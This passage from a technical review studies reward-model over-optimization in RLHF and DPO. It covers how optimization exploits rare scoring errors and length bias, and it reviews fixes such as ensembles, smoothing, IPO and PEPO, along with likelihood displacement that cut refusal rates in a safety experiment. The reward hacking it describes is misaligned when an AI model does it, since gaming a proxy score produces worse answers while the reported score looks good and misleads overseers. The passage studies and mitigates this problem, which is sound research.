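One of their examples was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten responses was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 with the small reward model and 0.48 with the gold one. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 with the small model and −0.34 with the gold one. With 30,000 responses, the winner was a definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model is therefore a poor judge of riddles. The experiment measures only how far the small models depart from it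 and leaves out any difference between the labels and what people wanted.

### Why optimization finds rare errors

Held-out comparisons test a reward model on typical responses, while optimization selects the responses the model scores highest. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a quirk that makes it worse but earns it a very high score. About 0.2% of held-out comparisons contain such a response, so getting them all wrong lowers the reward model's accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points. Best-of-1,000 sampling has a 63% chance of drawing at least one response with the quirk, and it selects such a response whenever it draws one. Reinforcement learning can make the quirk appear in nearly every response at a KL divergence of about $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$.

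Ordinary random error in the scores has a milder effect. Suppose the score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting for high scores then also selects for positive noise. If quality and noise have equal variance, true quality rises on average by only half as much as the score. But it still rises, so random error of this kind can't explain why the gold score eventually falls.

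The researchers attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better within the range labellers saw, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. Optimization then pushes answers beyond that range, where the rule fails.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found more direct evidence that training moves a language model towards responses with unreliable scores. They trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. When they trained a language model to maximize the average of the five scores, the variance among those scores nearly tripled. The language model was moving towards responses on which the reward models disagreed, so at least some of the scores were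 wrong.

### How far a given number of comparisons can go

The 2023 scaling laws did not include a formula for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. They treat the quality of each possible response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, they prove that the average gain in true quality is at most

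$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The best of $N$ random draws lies roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average, and choosing it costs a KL divergence of about $\log N$. Since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, they can't support a choice among more than that. Once $K$ exceeds the second term, moving the language model further brings no guaranteed benefit.

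More data therefore brings steeply diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6 and justifies at most about 6 more units of KL divergence.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula over this range with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, and did slightly better when about a third of the labels were randomly wrong. For the two larger reward models, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit best.

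The experiments used best-of-$N$ and a method that reweights existing responses, so the language model was never trained and could not start producing new kinds of response. The formula also gives only an upper limit on the gain, which explains why improvement stops but not why quality then falls.

### Ensembles, smoothing and fresh comparisons

An ensemble can reduce over-optimization if its members make different mistakes. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining their five reward models. The first used the average score and the second the lowest. The third subtracted a penalty for disagreement:

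$$R = \text{mean of the scores} - \lambda \times \text{variance of the scores}$$

One experiment optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter language model and judged it with a larger gold model. With best-of-12,500 sampling, ensembles improved the final gold score over single reward models by about 30%, and by about 75% when a random 25% of the training labels were wrong. Taking the ensemble's lowest score or penalizing disagreement among its members prevented over-optimization with or without the wrong labels. The plain average failed to prevent it when labels were wrong, because one member's very high score can still decide the outcome.

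In reinforcement learning, ensembles reduced over-optimization but needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to stop it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the final quality. With wrong labels, the language model trained with the disagreement penalty won 63% of comparisons against language models trained on single reward models. An ensemble of four or five reward models was enough.

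These tests favour ensembles, because random label errors affect each member somewhat differently. If labellers consistently favour longer responses, all five members learn the same rule, and comparing them doesn't reveal the bias. Ensembles also didn't make the responses accurate. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a model trained on a single reward model repeated that the airport was "a major hub" until it ran out of space. The models trained on ensembles avoided most of the repetition. However, Seattle–Tacoma airport is about 14 miles south of the city, and one of these models placed it 43 miles away and another about 70 miles east.

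Zhu and colleagues propose iterative data smoothing as a remedy, which changes the labels during training. After each epoch, every label becomes a weighted average of its old value and the reward model's prediction. In their experiments with language models, they gave the prediction a weight of 0.7. If the model gives a label a probability of 0.4 after the first epoch, the label drops from 1 to $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.58$. The model learns common patterns before their labels change much, but the label of a rare comparison moves towards 0.5 before the model can fit it.

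Zhu and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's dialogue data, relabelled by a six-billion-parameter reward model. Reward models of three sizes began to overfit after one or two epochs of ordinary training, but with smoothing their test loss kept falling. A language model trained against an ordinary reward model got worse after a few thousand steps, while one trained against a smoothed reward model kept improving.

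Part of the steady fall in loss may come from their decision to return to the best checkpoint on validation data at the end of each epoch. Smoothing also can't continue forever, because in their equations for two responses, the only stable end point gives both the same score. The method therefore works only if the labels change slowly relative to the length of training. If the reward model has wrongly learned that longer responses are better, smoothing moves the labels towards that mistake.

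Singhal and colleagues tried to remove length bias by changing the comparisons. In one method, they discarded data until longer and shorter responses won equally often. In another, they added comparisons in which a response to the prompt beats a response to a different prompt. The table shows each reward model's accuracy, followed by the correlation between its scores and response length.

| Dataset | Original data | Balanced by length | With mismatched responses added |
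|---|---|---|---|
| General questions (WebGPT) | 61.5%, 0.72 | 52.6%, −0.13 | 62.5%, 0.35 |
| Technical questions | 70%, 0.55 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 72.6%, 0.37 |
| Dialogues | 80%, 0.67 | 73.1%, 0.62 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points and barely reduced the correlation for dialogues. Adding mismatched responses reduced the correlation everywhere without hurting accuracy, but the benefit didn't reliably carry over to reinforcement learning. Language models trained with the added data won 49%, 58% and 44% of the time against those trained with the standard procedure.

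Fresh comparisons address the problem that training moves the language model away from the responses that labellers have seen. If a rare quirk has spread to half of the responses, new comparisons will contain many examples of it, and labellers can reject them. The 2023 scaling law gives an estimate of the benefit. If developers divide the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds and train a new reward model for each, the gain increases by

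$$\beta\, d \log k$$

In the earlier illustration, four rounds would raise the gain at the peak from 0.74 to 1.76. The researchers derived this result rather than measuring it, assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The formula must also fail for large $k$, since it predicts unlimited gains from ever shorter rounds. New comparisons also cannot correct a bias that the labellers share, such as a preference for longer responses.

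## What DPO does after it has fitted the comparisons

DPO has no separate reward model, and it learns from a fixed set of responses instead of sampling new ones during training. Models trained with DPO still get worse when trained too long, sometimes before the end of the first epoch. The loss doesn't limit how wide the margins can grow, and it doesn't directly limit the probability of responses outside the data.

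### Margins without a limit

Preference datasets often contain only one label for each pair of responses. DPO's loss treats that label as certain and approaches zero only as the implicit margin goes to infinity. A loss of 0.01 requires an implicit margin of 4.6. Dividing by $\beta = 0.1$ gives a change of 46 nats (units of the natural logarithm) in the log-ratio of the two responses' probabilities, which multiplies the odds between them by about $10^{20}$. A loss of 0.001 requires a change of 69 nats, or a factor of about $10^{30}$.

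These factors are less extreme than they look, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the whole 46 nats came from lowering the probability of a 200-token rejected response, each token would become about 21% less probable on average.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) argues that such labels cancel the KL penalty that DPO is supposed to inherit from RLHF. Suppose 80% of labellers would prefer response A to B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the true reward difference is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. At $\beta = 1$, the best solution makes the odds of A over B 4 times higher than in the reference model, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it makes them $4^{10}$, or about a million, times higher. But if the pair has only one label, in favour of A, the estimated preference is 100% and the estimated reward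 difference is infinite. The best solution then gives B a probability of zero, whatever $\beta$ is. A few more labels don't reliably solve the problem, since three independent labellers would still all agree 52% of the time.

The margin stays finite if the comparisons contradict one another, for example because two labellers disagreed about the same pair, or because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which no set of scores can satisfy. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a larger model can't remove this kind of error. The error can arise even when the preferences give a consistent order. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model requires A to beat C 88% of the time, but the rate among real labellers may be different. Zephyr's training data had only one pair per prompt, so there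 were few opportunities for such conflicts, and the model's perfect training accuracy shows that it could fit every comparison.

Azar and colleagues trace the problem to DPO and RLHF both using log-odds to convert preferences into rewards. Raising a response's chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% therefore counts as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. They suspect that RLHF suffers less in practice because developers regularize the reward model and don't fit it completely, which keeps its scores finite and the KL penalty effective. Singhal and colleagues' reward models had margins that mostly stayed near zero, which is consistent with incomplete fitting. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

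As a remedy, Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimization (IPO), which maximizes the probability of winning instead of its log-odds. A probability can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty keeps its force even when the labels look certain. In the notation used here, the loss for one comparison is, up to a constant factor,

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\frac{\hat m}{\beta} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

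The first term is the change in the log-ratio, and $1/(2\beta)$ is its target. At $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5 nats, a factor of about 150 in the odds, and the loss rises again if the change exceeds that. Suppose there are only two responses, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and labellers always prefer the first. DPO's best solution gives the first response 100% at every $\beta$ considered here, while IPO's gives it 99% at $\beta = 0.1$, 62% at $\beta = 1$ and 51% at $\beta = 10$.

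Azar and colleagues tested both losses in small simulations with three possible responses and 18,000 training steps. When one response had beaten both others, DPO gave it all the probability at every $\beta$ they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference when $\beta$ was large. They also warn that DPO drives the probability of a response that has never won towards zero. Real datasets will contain many responses that appear once and lose, because there are so many possible responses. Zhu and colleagues found the same problem with rare responses in reward models.

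Training a language model rarely gets near these end points. At an implicit margin of 4.6, a comparison's weight in the gradient is about one-fiftieth of its initial value, so further progress is slow and $\beta$ still affects where a run of ordinary length ends up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found a clear relation between $\beta$ and the final KL divergence in language models trained for one epoch. The KL constraint is therefore weaker than DPO's derivation suggests, but it still has an effect in practice.

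### Many models with the same loss

DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the two listed responses' probabilities, not on how much probability they have together. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that has three possible responses, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$. The data contain two conflicting labels, one preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ and the other preferring $y_2$ to $y_1$. The total loss is

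$$-\log \sigma(\hat m) - \log \sigma(-\hat m)$$

which is lowest at $\hat m = 0$. If the reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability, any model that also keeps them equal has the lowest possible loss. The probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) fit the labels as well as (0, 0, 1), where the model always writes a response that no labeller has seen. Strictly, the second solution is a limit, because the ratio of two zeros is undefined, but (0.001, 0.001, 0.998) has exactly the same loss as (0.5, 0.5, 0).

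This can happen even when the labels don't conflict. If the only label marks $y_1$ as preferred to $y_2$, a model with probabilities (0.9, 0.0001, 0.0999) has the same loss as one with (0.009, 0.000001, 0.990999), because in both cases $y_1$ is 9,000 times as likely as $y_2$. Yet the first model produces $y_1$ 90% of the time, and the second produces it 0.9% of the time.

In a real language model, unseen responses vastly outnumber those in the comparisons. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, while 92,000 comparisons contain at most 184,000 responses. Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as a logistic regression with one weight for every possible response to every prompt, in which the data leave nearly all the weights undetermined. Many solutions therefore fit the data, and which one training reaches depends on the starting model,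 the optimizer and how the network shares parameters between responses.

IPO doesn't solve this problem. Azar and colleagues prove that it has a unique solution when the comparisons cover every response the model could give, but infinitely many when they include $y_1$ and $y_2$ and leave out a third response, $y_3$. IPO limits how far the ratio between $y_1$ and $y_2$ can move but doesn't constrain the probability of $y_3$. In RLHF, a model that started to write $y_3$ would receive a score for it and incur the KL penalty. The score may be wrong, but new comparisons that include $y_3$ can correct it.

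Rafailov and colleagues used a small recurrent network to test whether training moves probability to unseen responses. The network chose one of three actions at each of three steps, which gives 27 possible sequences. They first trained it to imitate three sequences, then on a single comparison between two of those three. DPO, IPO and a third loss, SLiC, all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the comparison data, and the probability of the sequences in that data often fell. Repeated DPO runs with the same settings reached noticeably different solutions, as expected when many solutions have the same loss.

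### Likelihood displacement

In language models, too, the chosen response often becomes less likely during DPO. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement, which occurs when training reduces both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. Suppose both responses in a comparison start with a log-probability of −50. If the chosen one falls to −60 and the rejected one to −106, the log-ratio changes by 46 nats and the loss is 0.01 at $\beta = 0.1$, even though the chosen response has become 22,000 times less likely.

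A response with a log-probability of −50 has almost no probability to lose, so its decline barely affects what the model writes. Any harm or benefit comes from the update's effect on other responses. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for example because they mean the opposite.

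They first studied the simplest case, in which the model answers with one token and DPO trains on one comparison. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
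| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

In the first row, the model still gives the right answer, but with different capitalization or spacing. The other rows are more worrying because a model trained to prefer "No" became more likely to answer "Yes". IPO produced similar results, so limiting the margin doesn't prevent displacement.

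This happens because of how the network's last layer scores tokens. It represents each token by a vector, and a token's score is the inner product of its vector with the network's hidden state, a vector that summarizes the text so far. To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the hidden state in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". This also raises the score of any other token whose vector points in that direction.

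Suppose the vectors have a single dimension, which runs from negative to positive answers, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 1. The difference between "No" and "Never" is 1, so training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes the hidden state towards positive answers. If the model starts with probabilities of 85% for "No", 10% for "Never" and 5% for "Yes", a push of 3 units changes them to 4%, 0.02% and 96%, so the model now answers "Yes". The DPO loss at $\beta = 0.1$ still falls from 0.69 to 0.55, because "No" has gained 3 nats on "Never".

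When the two responses are similar, most of what they share cancels out of the difference, and training may push in a direction that has little to do with the preferred answer. For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H^+$ is the sum of the hidden states over the tokens of the chosen response, and $H^-$ the same for the rejected one, then

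$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

A higher score predicts more displacement. The derivation assumes that training can change each hidden state freely, which isn't true of a real network, so the researchers tested the prediction on UltraFeedback, a dataset used to train Zephyr. They trained models on groups of 512 comparisons, with CHES scores varying between groups. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in groups with low scores. Two simpler measures of similarity, one of them the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict displacement.

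Displacement did the most harm in an experiment on safety. Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B models, which already refused most dangerous requests, refuse more of them. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and the researchers labeled refusals as preferred over compliant answers. When both responses were refusals, as they were for more than 70% of the requests, another reward model picked the better one. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out requests. More refusals were the only goal of the training, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the result.

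Keeping only the 5% of comparisons with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a loss term that rewards imitating the chosen response also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. Most of the discarded comparisons paired two refusals or two compliant answers. Each label was sensible, since one refusal can be better than another, but these comparisons didn't teach the model to refuse.

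However, displacement is often harmless. DPO has improved many chat models even though the probability of chosen responses commonly falls. Rafailov and colleagues point out that some fall is expected if the reference model has already learned to imitate the chosen responses. The average change in the log-probability of those responses is then roughly minus the KL divergence of the reference model from the trained one, so it must be negative once the two models differ. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the quality of summaries at first improved as this average fell, then got worse.

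In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) came to a similar conclusion with Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models. Neither a higher probability for the chosen responses nor a wider margin reliably meant better answers. Models that gave the chosen responses a high probability recalled facts better, while those that gave them a slightly lower probability wrote more varied text and answered new prompts better. They suggest watching for two signs that this probability has fallen too far, both of which developers can compute without a judge. One is a drop in the total probability of the model's ten most likely next tokens, which makes the output more random. The other is that probability spreads more evenly among those ten tokens and then becomes less even again, because tokens outside the chosen response are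 taking over.

### Worse summaries within a single epoch

Experiments by Rafailov and colleagues show how soon DPO can go wrong. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 comparisons. After SFT on the same task, each model trained for one epoch with DPO, IPO or SLiC. SLiC's loss falls linearly as the implicit margin grows and is zero once the margin reaches 1. The researchers tried seven values of $\beta$ for each loss and model size. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the dataset's human-written ones.

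For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With loose constraints (small $\beta$), the largest models were often best after about 25% of the epoch and got worse from then on, while the KL divergence kept growing. At a batch size of 128, a quarter of the epoch is about 180 steps, which is only about 30 steps after the learning rate reached its peak at step 150.

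At that point the model had not seen any comparison twice, so repeated data can't explain the decline. A few summaries may have appeared in several comparisons, as responses did in InstructGPT's data. But a model can also get worse without memorizing anything, if training on each new comparison shifts probability towards poor responses that appear in none of the comparisons.

With 256 posts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small differences between two checkpoints could be noise. The rise and fall in win rate is less likely to be noise because it appears across many runs. Rafailov and colleagues also found the same pattern in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on Anthropic's dialogue data. The over-optimization law for RLHF, with the win rate in place of the gold score, fit the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.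 A quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fit about equally well, so the results are stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for the law's formula.

Larger models declined less. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from the reference model at the same settings and began to over-optimize almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model did much better, and with IPO it showed little or no decline.

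SLiC and DPO declined to a similar degree, although SLiC stops training on a comparison once its margin reaches 1. This suggests that unlimited margins aren't the main cause of the damage in short runs. A more likely cause is that both methods are free to move probability to unseen responses. IPO is too, but it also reduces margins that overshoot their target, which may be why it kept the KL divergence lower.

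The models got worse partly because they learned rules that didn't hold outside the training data. When Rafailov and colleagues tried to predict a response's implicit reward from its length alone, the prediction worked best for the smallest models and those with the tightest KL constraint. They suggest that a model relies on the simplest feature that predicts the labels when it has little capacity or must stay close to the reference model. Penalizing length changed the relationship between win rate and KL divergence, but the models still got worse with too much training.

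Neither the loss nor the ranking accuracy of DPO and SLiC was much related to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The relation disappeared among models of the same size.

Wills and colleagues help explain this gap. They prove that if a model's loss on new comparisons is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible, its ranking accuracy is within $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ of the highest possible. A loss within 0.02 of the best therefore guarantees an accuracy within 20 percentage points of the best. But in DPO, ranking accuracy measures only how often training has shifted the odds towards the preferred response. A model can rank a pair correctly even when both responses have become less likely, or when the rejected response is still more likely than the preferred one.

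### Implicit rewards on unfamiliar responses

As DPO changes what a model writes, its implicit reward has to score responses that look less and less like the training data. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* compares implicit rewards with ordinary reward models in this situation. Both kinds were trained on the same comparisons, starting from Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters and from Mistral 7B. Each model was trained on one of three datasets, then tested on held-out comparisons from that dataset and on five other datasets.

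On familiar data, DPO's implicit reward and the ordinary reward model were equally good, with the ordinary model more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On unfamiliar data, the ordinary model was more accurate in over 90% of them. The implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average across all the shifted tests, and 7% less accurate in the worst case. It also did worse when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, or when only the source of the responses changed.

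These differences are modest, and the two kinds of model were trained differently. The ordinary reward models trained for one epoch, while DPO trained for two at a lower learning rate. But the researchers had tuned both, and the two did equally well on familiar data, so it is unlikely that DPO was simply undertrained.

Small errors in ranking can still matter when a model trains on its own responses. In iterative DPO, the model writes new responses, a reward model labels them, and the model is then trained on the labeled responses with DPO. One ordinary round of DPO raised the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 from 5.9% to 10.1%. Two further rounds raised it to 13.9% when a separate reward model labeled the responses, but only to 11.1% when the labels came from the implicit reward of the model being trained.

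### An ensemble of DPO models

Barla and colleagues propose PEPO, a method that limits the drift towards unseen responses without new data. It divides the comparisons into $L$ separate parts and trains a small set of added weights (LoRA) on each part, using a slightly more cautious version of the DPO loss. In the simplified form they use for most of their experiments, the ensemble gives each possible next token the lowest probability any member gives it, then rescales these probabilities to add up to one.

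Suppose one member of the ensemble gives three tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30, and another gives them 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. The lowest values for each token are 0.60, 0.10 and 0.01, which become about 85%, 14% and 1% after rescaling. The ensemble almost never picks the third token, even though the first member gave it 30%, because the second member gave it only 1%.

Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee for a full-response version of the method. It depends on how well the data cover the responses of a good model, measured by

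$$C^\star = \sum_x \nu_0(x) \sum_y \frac{\pi^\star(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\nu_0$ is the distribution of prompts, $\pi^\star$ is the good model and $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the unknown distribution from which the responses in the data came. If the good model always gives a response that makes up 1% of the data, $C^\star$ is 100. The corresponding guarantee for DPO depends on the worst case over all possible models. If some bad response makes up only a millionth of the data, that number is a million, because DPO might overrate the bad response and there would be too little data to correct it.

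The proof covers only a finite list of prompts and responses, and the number of comparisons it requires grows with the square of the number of responses. It therefore explains why caution helps but does not give a usable bound for language models.

In experiments on UltraFeedback, the win rate of ordinary DPO against the starting model rose for the first few epochs and then dropped considerably. The win rate of PEPO, which used an ensemble of two members for 7-billion-parameter models and three for Llama 3.1 8B, rose and then levelled off. Larger ensembles of the 7-billion-parameter models did worse because each member had less data. At its best epoch, PEPO's win rate was 76.1% for Llama and 87.2% for Mistral, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for the better of two other methods designed to prevent over-optimization.

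These figures show each method at its best epoch, which a developer couldn't have identified without a judge. The exact version of PEPO is also slow because it generates whole responses and rejects those on which the members disagree. It took about 80 hours on a test that the token-by-token version finished in just over an hour.

PEPO should work best when its members drift in different directions. In the example of "No" and "Never", every member would start with the same token vectors and push the hidden state towards "Yes", so even the lowest probability for "Yes" among them would be high. A preference for longer responses throughout the dataset would also be a problem, as it is for Coste and colleagues' reward-model ensembles. Barla and colleagues tested neither case.

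### Why Zephyr could train for longer

Zephyr's chat scores were best after three epochs of DPO, while some of the Pythia models were best after a quarter of an epoch. The table compares these results with two others that used Zephyr's dataset.

| Experiment | Model | Comparisons | Peak learning rate | $\beta$ | When responses were best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.1 | After three epochs, the longest run |
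| Rafailov and colleagues | Pythia, 1B to 6.9B | Reddit summaries | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | Seven values | After about a quarter of an epoch, when $\beta$ was small |
| Shi and colleagues | Command R 7B | UltraFeedback | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ or $10^{-5}$ | Six values | Within about half an epoch, when margins grew very wide |
| Barla and colleagues | Several, including Zephyr's SFT model | UltraFeedback | $10^{-5}$ | 0.1 | After the first few epochs |

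No experiment has varied all these factors, so any explanation of the difference is partly inference. A low learning rate can't be enough, because Zephyr and the Pythia models had the same one, but it may still be necessary. Shi and colleagues used Zephyr's dataset with a learning rate 10 to 20 times higher, and some of their models got worse after 1,000 steps, when they had seen about half of the comparisons once.

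The value of $\beta$ probably matters as well. The early peaks occurred mainly with loose constraints, and Zephyr used a moderate value of 0.1. But the same $\beta$ can allow different amounts of movement in different models, as the Pythia results show, so 0.1 isn't a safe setting in general.

Zephyr also started from Mistral 7B, which is far more capable than Pythia 6.9B although about the same size. If greater capability protects a model as greater size did among the Pythia models, Mistral should tolerate more training. It may represent quality well enough to rely less on simple features such as length.

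The data and the judges differ in ways that favour Zephyr. GPT-4 judged both Zephyr's training data and its benchmarks, so learning GPT-4's preferences would raise the scores. The Pythia models learned from human labels, but a GPT-4 model judged their outputs, so learning the labellers' preferences in more detail could stop raising their scores sooner. Length may add to this difference, because a chat judge that favours long answers gives higher scores as answers get longer, whereas a summary eventually becomes too long to be good.

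The timing of the tests may explain some of the contrast. The Zephyr paper reports scores at the end of whole epochs, so a brief peak and decline within the first epoch would not have shown up. The first epoch did add surprisingly little to Zephyr's AlpacaEval win rate.

Barla and colleagues' DPO runs come closest to a longer version of Zephyr's training. They included Zephyr's SFT model, its dataset and its $\beta$, but used LoRA with a learning rate 20 times higher, and Llama 3 70B as the judge. LoRA normally needs a higher learning rate, so the model didn't necessarily change 20 times as fast. The win rate rose for the first few epochs before it fell, and the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was not the best. If full training at Zephyr's lower rate goes the same way, Zephyr's developers stopped while the model was still improving, and enough additional epochs would have made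 it worse.

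## When validation loss ranks models correctly

Validation loss did not identify the best checkpoint in Barla and colleagues' DPO runs. Overconfidence alone can make this loss rise.

Suppose a model ranks 75% of held-out pairs correctly and all its margins, right or wrong, have the same size $m$. Its validation loss is

$$0.75\log(1+e^{-m}) + 0.25\log(1+e^{m}) = \log(1+e^{-m}) + 0.25\,m$$

The loss is 0.563 with margins of 1 and 1.257 with margins of 5. When the margins are large, the logarithm is close to zero, and each extra unit of margin adds 0.25, the share of wrong rankings, to the loss. The lowest possible loss at this accuracy is 0.562, at a margin of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, where the model's confidence in each ranking is exactly 75%.

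Dividing every margin by five would bring the loss back from 1.257 to 0.563. To find out why a validation loss has risen, a developer can search for the single divisor that minimizes it. If the minimized loss is still higher than the loss before the rise, the rankings or the relative sizes of the margins have also got worse.

Larger margins are harmless in a reward model used only to pick the best of several responses, because multiplying all its scores by five never changes which response scores highest. In RLHF, the same multiplication effectively cuts the KL penalty to a fifth, unless the developers rescale the scores first, as they commonly do.

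In DPO, a larger margin means the model has moved further from the reference model. At $\beta = 0.1$, margins of 1 and 5 correspond to changes of 10 and 50 nats in the log-ratio of the two responses' probabilities. A DPO loss that rises while accuracy holds steady therefore shows that the model has moved further away, but not whether the move made its responses worse. Among Rafailov and colleagues' models of the same size, loss had no clear relation to win rate.

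### Different settings of one recipe

The evidence that validation loss can rank models is better for supervised fine-tuning. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained models on four tasks from business customers (security, leasing, support and docs). They had built a test for each task with the customer, and a language model graded the answers.

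One study compared the loss on 200 held-out examples per task with the judged quality of the model's own answers to the same prompts, for 224 training runs. The runs used Qwen3-8B or Llama 3.1 8B, with either full fine-tuning or LoRA, and differed in learning rate and batch size. Each lasted one epoch on 5,000 examples. The study dropped four runs because their models often wrote answers that never ended.

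When the model, task and training method were fixed, runs with lower validation loss tended to give better answers. The Spearman correlation between loss and quality, which would be −1 if lower loss always meant better answers, ranged from −0.38 for full fine-tuning of Qwen to −0.88 for LoRA on the same model. For full fine-tuning of Qwen, the correlation disappeared on two of the four tasks, where the eight runs had very similar losses. Loss is probably more useful for telling a bad learning rate from a good one than for choosing between two good ones.

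Similarly, replacing AdamW, the usual optimizer, with the newer Muon lowered the loss slightly on every task, by at most 0.012, but made no clear difference to judged quality.

Loss did not rank models reliably across model families. Among nine base models, before any fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.35, although it was negative on every task within the Qwen family and within the Llama family. On some tasks, Llama models predicted the target answers better than Qwen models of similar size but wrote worse answers. This may be partly because the two families divide text into tokens differently, so their average losses per token aren't directly comparable. This evidence is weaker than the results within a recipe because it includes only three Llama models.

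Losses on different datasets are even less comparable. The choice of dataset explained 56% to 87% of the variation in final loss, mostly because the datasets had very different amounts of text per example.

O'Neill and colleagues built their training data in a way that favoured a close relation between loss and quality. A model drafted each answer, an evaluator graded it and explained any failure, and the model revised it until it passed. A judge then assessed the trained models by the same criteria. A model with low loss was good at predicting answers the judge had already approved, so the researchers warn that the judge is not independent of the training. Ordinary comparisons contain many more contradictory labels, so validation loss on them is likely to be a less reliable guide to quality.

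### The number of epochs

Validation loss did not track judged quality when O'Neill and colleagues varied the length of training. They trained both 8-billion-parameter models in separate runs of one, two, four and eight epochs. For every task and both training methods, validation loss was lowest by about two epochs and then rose until the eighth, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. Judged quality held steady or improved, as human ratings had in InstructGPT's SFT stage.

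Longer training did harm the models in a way the task judges didn't measure. On IFEval, a test of whether a model obeys explicit instructions such as a word limit, scores fell with more epochs in about half of the cases. Full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on the support task lowered its score from 0.78 to 0.73 after two epochs and to 0.34 after eight.

Stopping at the lowest validation loss would have avoided most of this decline, but largely by luck, since the validation examples contained only the trained task. In another experiment on the support task, two eight-epoch runs ended with almost the same validation loss, 0.13 and 0.14, but the run with a constant learning rate scored 0.15 on IFEval, while the one whose learning rate fell during training scored 0.39.

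New examples helped more than repeating old ones. For the same total number of examples processed, training on 10,000 different examples gave a loss 16% lower on average than repeating 5,000. Even with 10,000 or 15,000 examples, four epochs gave a higher loss than one or two in all 12 cases.

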